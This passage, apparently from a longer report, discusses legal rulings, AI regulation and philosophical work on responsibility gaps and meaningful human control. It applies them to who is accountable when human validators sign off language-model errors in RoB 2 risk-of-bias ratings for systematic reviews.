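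The EU Court of Justice considered the second possibility in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

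The court rejected this argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

The practical concern was that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the rule would not cover SCHUFA. A person refused a loan would then have nobody to ask about the score, because the lender had never seen the calculation and usually could not explain it.

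In the three-part arrangement, the derived judgement resembles the score and the validator resembles the lender. Under the SCHUFA test, responsibility would depend on how strongly validators rely on the derived judgement, whatever their formal power to override it. If they almost always adopted it because the software had produced it, the producer of the judgement would have duties of its own. The joint statement, by contrast, keeps responsibility with the last person in the sequence.

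However, as with the Dane County judges, decisions that often agree with the score are weak evidence that the lender relies on it, because the lender might have refused many low-scoring applicants anyway. A better test is whether decisions change when the score changes and the other facts stay the same.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. Advisers at the employment service made the final decision about each person's support. The court held that the estimate could still be the decision itself if it largely determined what the advisers did.

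In an earlier Dutch case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. A review team asked to prove that its own check had substance would need more evidence than a name in a sign-off box.

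Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted before these cases, a real check requires a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A validator with full authority to change a finished rating would still fail this standard if they approved it without opening the trial report, or if they read the report but lacked the training to apply RoB 2.

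The Court of Justice ruled again on automated credit checks in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Software can easily do this for the RoB 2 algorithm by changing one answer and showing the new rating. It is much harder to show what would have made the language model give a different answer.

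Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful, but does not itself specify how long a person must spend on a case or what they must read.

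The Act also relaxes the earlier UK rules by letting organisations make significant automated decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards protect the person affected by a decision. They do not apply to a trial that receives a wrong rating, although its investigators can write to the journal.

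### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Under the GDPR, courts usually examine human involvement after someone complains. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires companies to plan for human involvement before anyone uses a high-risk system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This resembles the traditional use of two independent reviewers for each trial.

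Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act therefore divides responsibility for effective oversight between the provider, which must make errors detectable, and the user organisation, which must ensure that a capable person can act on them.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A Commission proposal takes effect only once the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so the current consolidated text of the Act is the place to check the exact dates.

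Rating trials for a systematic review is not on the high-risk list, and the Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A review team could adopt the same division of duties voluntarily. The developer of its software would have to show each quotation beside the answer and keep the original answers, and the reviewers' employer would have to give them the training and time to read the trial reports. At present, the joint statement holds authors accountable for the rating whether or not anyone has provided these things.

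## Is it fair to hold the person who validates responsible?

The joint position statement makes authors accountable for a rating even if nobody gave them the time or information to check it. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether an editor asks them to explain and correct a wrong rating or blames them for it. The literature is mostly about blame, and mostly about aircraft, cars and government algorithms, so its arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a reviewer checking RoB 2 answers.

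### The case for holding the signer fully responsible

Readers need someone who can explain a rating and correct it. A model cannot do this, and a reader who had to choose between writing to a software company, a model provider and Cochrane might well give up. A named signer solves that problem and also has a reason to check carefully. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) similarly argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people who can regularly escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm.

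The signer may also have chosen to use the tool. Matthias (2004) explains in *The responsibility gap* that an ordinary machine's manual describes what it does in normal use, and an operator who runs it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. By this reasoning, a reviewer who knows that a model gets about one answer in six wrong, and uses it anyway, has accepted that risk.

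These arguments are sound, but they do not show that the validator is fully responsible. The need for an explanation is a reason to make the validator answerable for the decision, but an author can answer for a co-author's mistake without deserving blame for it. The argument that the validator chose the tool fails if the review's lead picked it and the validator joined later.

A known error rate also differs from a manual, because a reviewer can use it to estimate how many answers are wrong but not which ones. Even so, a reviewer who knows that one answer in six is wrong has good reason to check them all, and is at fault for not doing so if there was time. Matthias therefore goes too far here in dismissing statistics about a machine's overall performance because they don't identify individual errors.

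### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from a misleading reading on another tank. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident.

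Formal rules can also shift blame onto the person. US regulations make the pilot the "final authority" on the operation of an aircraft. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

Suppose the terms of use for risk-of-bias software require a person to verify every answer. Any wrong answer in a published review is then the validator's failure by definition, even if the screen made the error almost impossible to see. Elish describes a similar proposal from Tesla in 2015, under which a driver would approve an automated lane change with a single click of the turn signal, and the manoeuvre would then count as the driver's decision.

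Her article also contains the best argument against applying the idea everywhere. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians, who could not have known that it had malfunctioned. The accidents also became public only after months of investigation. Wrong risk-of-bias ratings usually come to light slowly too, and without press coverage, so people are less likely to rush to blame the nearest person.

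Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not argue that operators are never at fault. Validators also differ from pilots in what limits their time. The crew of Air France Flight 447, another of her examples, had less than five minutes between the failure of their speed sensors and the crash. A trial report does not change while a reviewer reads it, so if a validator has only two minutes, someone chose that limit.

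### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that require human oversight. He argues that people are generally unable to provide this oversight, so the policies give governments false confidence in flawed algorithms and allow agencies and vendors to avoid accountability for the harm. A university news item, *Green* (Hindi, 2025), quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

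A review can create the same false confidence. Readers who see in its methods section that a person validated all the ratings may trust a model they would otherwise question. That statement also identifies someone to blame if a rating turns out to be wrong.

Better oversight is possible. The judges and the ROBOTO2 users did not approve everything, and people resist wrong advice better when they can see that the evidence does not support it. A review team can also give its validators more time and better screens than a welfare office can give its caseworkers.

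Green's proposal would still require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review and approve that justification before the agency adopts the algorithm. The joint position statement already asks authors to justify their tool in the protocol, but not to show that their validators can catch its errors. A team could add the results of a test with planted errors to the protocol, and its peer reviewers could judge whether those results were good enough.

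His criticism therefore applies most strongly to a sign-off that nobody has tested, and is weaker as a prediction about all checks, because most of the evidence comes from settings where people had less information than a well-equipped reviewer would have.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, so it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any of them. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, and he also rejected holding the whole group responsible.

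Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. According to Elish's summary, Nissenbaum described it as one of four barriers to answerability, along with bugs, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without being liable for it. All four could apply to a risk-of-bias rating, since several parties contribute to it, the developer may treat a misreading as an unavoidable bug, the validator may blame the model, and the software licence may exclude liability.

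A good record makes it easier to assign responsibility, because an editor can see who did what. But it may show a series of reasonable steps that still led to a wrong rating. Suppose the developer displays only three passages per question to keep the screen readable, the lead allows a few minutes per trial because the funder wants the review by spring, and the validator works through the list as instructed. As a result, nobody reads the trial report. None of them intended this, and each can defend their own decision.

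### The responsibility gap, and whether a public procedure narrows it

In the problem of many hands, it is hard to tell which of several people is responsible. Matthias argues that with some machines, there may be no responsible person. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they know the relevant facts and have control over what happens. Machines that learn can behave in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted, so society must either stop using them or accept a "responsibility gap".

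He contrasts neural networks with older expert systems. An expert system contains explicit rules that a person can inspect and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules, so people can only test it and observe what it does.

AI-assisted RoB 2 assessment uses both a neural network (the language model) and explicit rules (the code that applies the flowcharts). Anyone can predict and check what the code does, so there is no responsibility gap in that step.

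The public procedure also helps validators deal with the model's unpredictability. If a model rates a trial "high" directly, a validator may not know which of its many claims to check. Under RoB 2, the validator knows that a "no" on allocation concealment is enough to make the result "high". They cannot predict whether the model will answer that question correctly, but they can foresee the effect of accepting a wrong answer. The procedure therefore gives validators more knowledge and control, which narrows the gap and makes it fair to expect more of them.

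It is fair to hold the validator responsible only if they can see the model's answers. If the screen shows only the final rating, they can't apply the procedure, even though it is public. A well-known procedure could even make matters worse by lending Cochrane's authority to a rating based on a misread sentence.

Matthias considers human checking only briefly, in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the developers built the program for places that have no expert. He writes that if every machine came with an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. This is only partly true for risk of bias, because checking an answer can be quicker than finding it, as it was in the consultancy's review of movement disorders. But the less time a team spends checking, the more its position resembles that of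 a team with no expert.

Other philosophers think the responsibility gap is less serious. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create one, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related argument by Simpson and Müller: society accepts that nobody is to blame when a bridge collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions, and it could accept the same for AI if the risks are fairly distributed and as low as is technically feasible.

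Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that this argument assumes an answer to the hardest question, what counts as reasonable care. Unlike bridge engineering, evidence synthesis has no established standards yet for models or for the people who check them, so "we took reasonable precautions" is hard to test. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against leaving the standard to technical experts, who may set it to suit their own profession.

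### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four. The examples from systematic reviews in this table are illustrations.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Harm occurs, but nobody deserves blame | A model makes an error that nobody could have expected or noticed |
| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their own decisions to others | A validator cannot tell a co-author why a trial has a "high" rating |
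| Public accountability | A public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens | A health agency refuses to fund a treatment and cannot explain the ratings behind the refusal |
| Active responsibility | People do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it | A developer measures the model's accuracy but not whether users can spot its errors |

Closing one gap may leave the others open. A company can agree to compensate anyone harmed by its software, but the validator still cannot explain the rating. A rule that the signer always takes the blame would formally close the culpability gap but give the developer less reason to improve the screen.

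Their proposed remedy is "meaningful human control", a theory that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. Its two conditions, called tracking and tracing, apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and organisations.

Tracking means that the arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. In the nasal-spray trial, an independent pharmacy kept the randomisation list, which is a reason to doubt the model's "no" on concealment. The arrangement tracks that reason only if the reviewer sees the sentence about the pharmacy and can change the answer, and so the rating.

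Tracing requires at least one person involved in the design, development or use of the system to understand what it can and cannot do, to be aware of their own moral responsibility for its behaviour, and to be able to live up to that responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn of cases where no single person meets all these conditions. The managers of a car company may have the technical ability to prevent accidents but not the motivation, while the drivers have the motivation but not the skill. In a systematic review, the developer may know the model's typical mistakes but never read the trials, while the validator can assess trials but doesn't know those mistakes.

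The theory does not require anyone to understand how a model reaches an answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who allows a car on the road, knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, can be culpable for that decision. The same reasoning applies to a lead who knows that the model makes mistakes and still leaves validators no time to find them.

The theory's weakness is that "relevant" reasons and "sufficient" knowledge are matters of judgement. Two people could accept both conditions and still disagree about whether ten minutes per trial is enough. The article presents the approach as an untested proposal that needs further work.

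### Two validators of the same wrong rating

Suppose two review teams use the same model on the nasal-spray trial. Both times, the model wrongly answers "no" on allocation concealment, the code correctly derives "high" from that answer, and a validator signs the rating.

One validator sees only the finished rating, has two minutes, and can approve it or refuse to sign. The other sees each answer beside its quotation, has half an hour, and can correct answers or override the rating. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both the same degree of responsibility if either could have stopped the error. The table shows why blaming them equally would still be unfair, and how the same test applies to the other people involved.

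| Party | What they knew | What they could control | What they could reasonably have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator with two minutes | That the model sometimes makes mistakes | Whether to sign | Refuse to sign, or state that they had not checked the answers |
| Validator with half an hour | That the quoted sentence did not support "no" | The answer and the rating | Correct the answer |
| Developer of the tool | How often the model gets such questions wrong, if they had tested it | What the screen shows and what users learn about errors | Show the evidence by default and warn about common mistakes |
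| Authors of RoB 2 | That wrong answers can produce wrong ratings | The rules and the guidance | Very little about this rating |
| Lead of the review | How much time and evidence the validator had | The choice of tool, the settings and the schedule | Allow more time, or test whether the check worked |

The validator who had half an hour deserves blame for missing the error. The sentence about the pharmacy was on the screen, and a trained reviewer would have seen that it did not support the answer. The case would be harder to judge if the model had answered "yes" and quoted a sentence that seemed to prove it, while another page of the report showed that recruiters could see the next allocation. A careful validator would have looked for such a passage, but people are known to relax when the evidence seems to fit. Missing it would be more understandable, especially if nobody had warned the validator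 about automation bias.

The validator with two minutes could not have found the error, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing it. They may still be at fault if they signed a statement that they had checked the answers, because they knowingly misled readers. An honest note such as "approved without checking the answers" would have taken a few seconds.

A professor can realistically refuse to sign, but this is harder for a research assistant whose contract is up for renewal. It is also fairer to hold validators responsible if they set the schedule themselves. A senior reviewer who chose two minutes per trial in order to finish early cannot use lack of time as an excuse.

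The two-minute check also undermines the best argument for holding the signer responsible, which is that readers need someone who can explain the rating. If an editor asks why the nasal-spray result is rated "high", this validator can only reply that the software produced that rating, and someone else on the team has to read the trial to explain it.

### The developer, the authors of the procedure and the lead

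The lead deserves most of the blame for the two-minute case. Checking 40 trials takes 80 minutes at two minutes each and 20 hours at half an hour each. A lead who saves those hours has chosen to accept more errors. There were quicker options than a full check, such as having validators examine only the answers that determine the rating. In the other team, the lead provided what the validator needed and is much less at fault, though still answerable as an author.

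The developer's share of the responsibility depends on what the tool could show. If it could show quotations and the lead switched them off, the developer is hardly to blame. If it could show only a finished rating and the developer advertised it as allowing "full human oversight", the developer helped to create a check that could not work. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers, even where the machine's behaviour is unpredictable. It would be harsh to expect as much from a university group that releases a free prototype as from a company selling to hundreds of review teams, but both can publish their tools' known error rates.

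RoB 2's developers are not to blame for this rating, since their algorithm worked as intended. But the algorithm conflicts with the written guidance on baseline differences, and software can now repeat that conflict across thousands of trials, which gives the developers a stronger reason to resolve it.

### Dividing accountability by layers

Several parties can therefore be at fault in different ways, and a team needs a method for dividing the duties before anything goes wrong. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, propose one, based on a review of 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents. Their framework has four layers, each with its own records and accountable parties:

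- **Model and provenance.** The model's provider, and anyone who trains it further, document what it is and how they tested it.
- **Application.** The developer and the organisation using the tool answer for the sources it retrieves, its safeguards and its logs.
- **Human oversight.** The organisation and the professional who reviews the output answer for the quality of that review.
- **Governance and redress.** The organisation assigns roles, audits the system, investigates incidents and corrects harm.

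This improves on a rule that mentions only the signer. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish "ceremonial" review, which is only a formal sign-off, from "substantive" review, in which a person examines the evidence and reasoning. They want organisations to specify what the reviewer checks, when, with what information and with what authority. A lead who had to specify this for the two-minute validator would struggle to describe the check as substantive.

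However, the framework makes both the organisation and the professional accountable in the oversight layer, and does not settle how to divide the blame between them when the organisation allowed too little time. It also calls for a named individual for every sign-off. That helps an editor who wants an explanation, but it could create a moral crumple zone if the record names the validator and identifies the people who set the schedule only as "the organisation".

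The framework also has no clear place for the people who write a published procedure. Those who wrote RoB 2 neither supply the model nor build the application. Their role is closest to the application layer, but placing it there would make the developer answer for rules that Cochrane published and the developer only copied.

Chaturvedi and colleagues state that their framework assumes a single output, which a person reviews before anyone acts on it. A RoB 2 assessment contains many answers and several judgements. The two-minute validator has reviewed the overall judgement but none of the answers, so the team appears to comply only if the overall judgement counts as the output. A team that adopts the framework for RoB 2 should therefore apply it to each answer.

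Even then, a person who reviews one trial at a time may not notice a mistake that affects many trials, such as a miscopied rule. The framework provides for continuous monitoring, which could catch such a mistake if someone compares results across the review.

The assumption fails completely for AI agents, which take a series of actions on their own. An agent might search for a trial's protocol, fail to find it, and answer all the questions without it before a person sees anything. Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest people would need to authorise actions in advance and be able to interrupt or reverse them. They describe the framework as a synthesis of existing research that nobody has yet validated in practice.

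### Disputes about values and disputes about evidence

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone knew how well each kind of check worked. One is whether a profession may blame someone who could not have prevented an error, on the grounds that a simple rule keeps everyone careful and saves editors from investigating. People who care most about fairness to individuals will say no, and those who care most about reliable reviews may say yes. Another is whether to accept errors for which nobody is to blame if the model reduces the total number. Simpson and Müller would accept some under their conditions, while Santoni de Sio and Mecacci put more weight on preserving people's ability to explain and take responsibility for what they do.

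Other disagreements, such as the one over Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively, depend on facts that researchers could establish. A trial could randomly assign reviewers to two minutes or half an hour per assessment, with or without quotations, and count how many planted errors they find. If reviewers with half an hour and quotations caught nearly all the errors, holding such reviewers to a high standard would be much easier to defend. If they still missed half, blaming an individual for one missed error would look less fair, and the case for changing the tool or the procedure would be stronger.

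Researchers could also test the argument that a named signer checks more carefully. They could tell half the reviewers that their names will appear beside their ratings, then compare the two groups' error rates. The benefit might be large when reviewers have time to check, but negligible when they have only two minutes and the evidence they need isn't on the screen.

It is harder to test whether validators are becoming moral crumple zones, because evidence alone cannot show how much blame a person deserves. Researchers could still examine published corrections and record whom the authors hold responsible, how much time that person had, and who decided how much time to allow.
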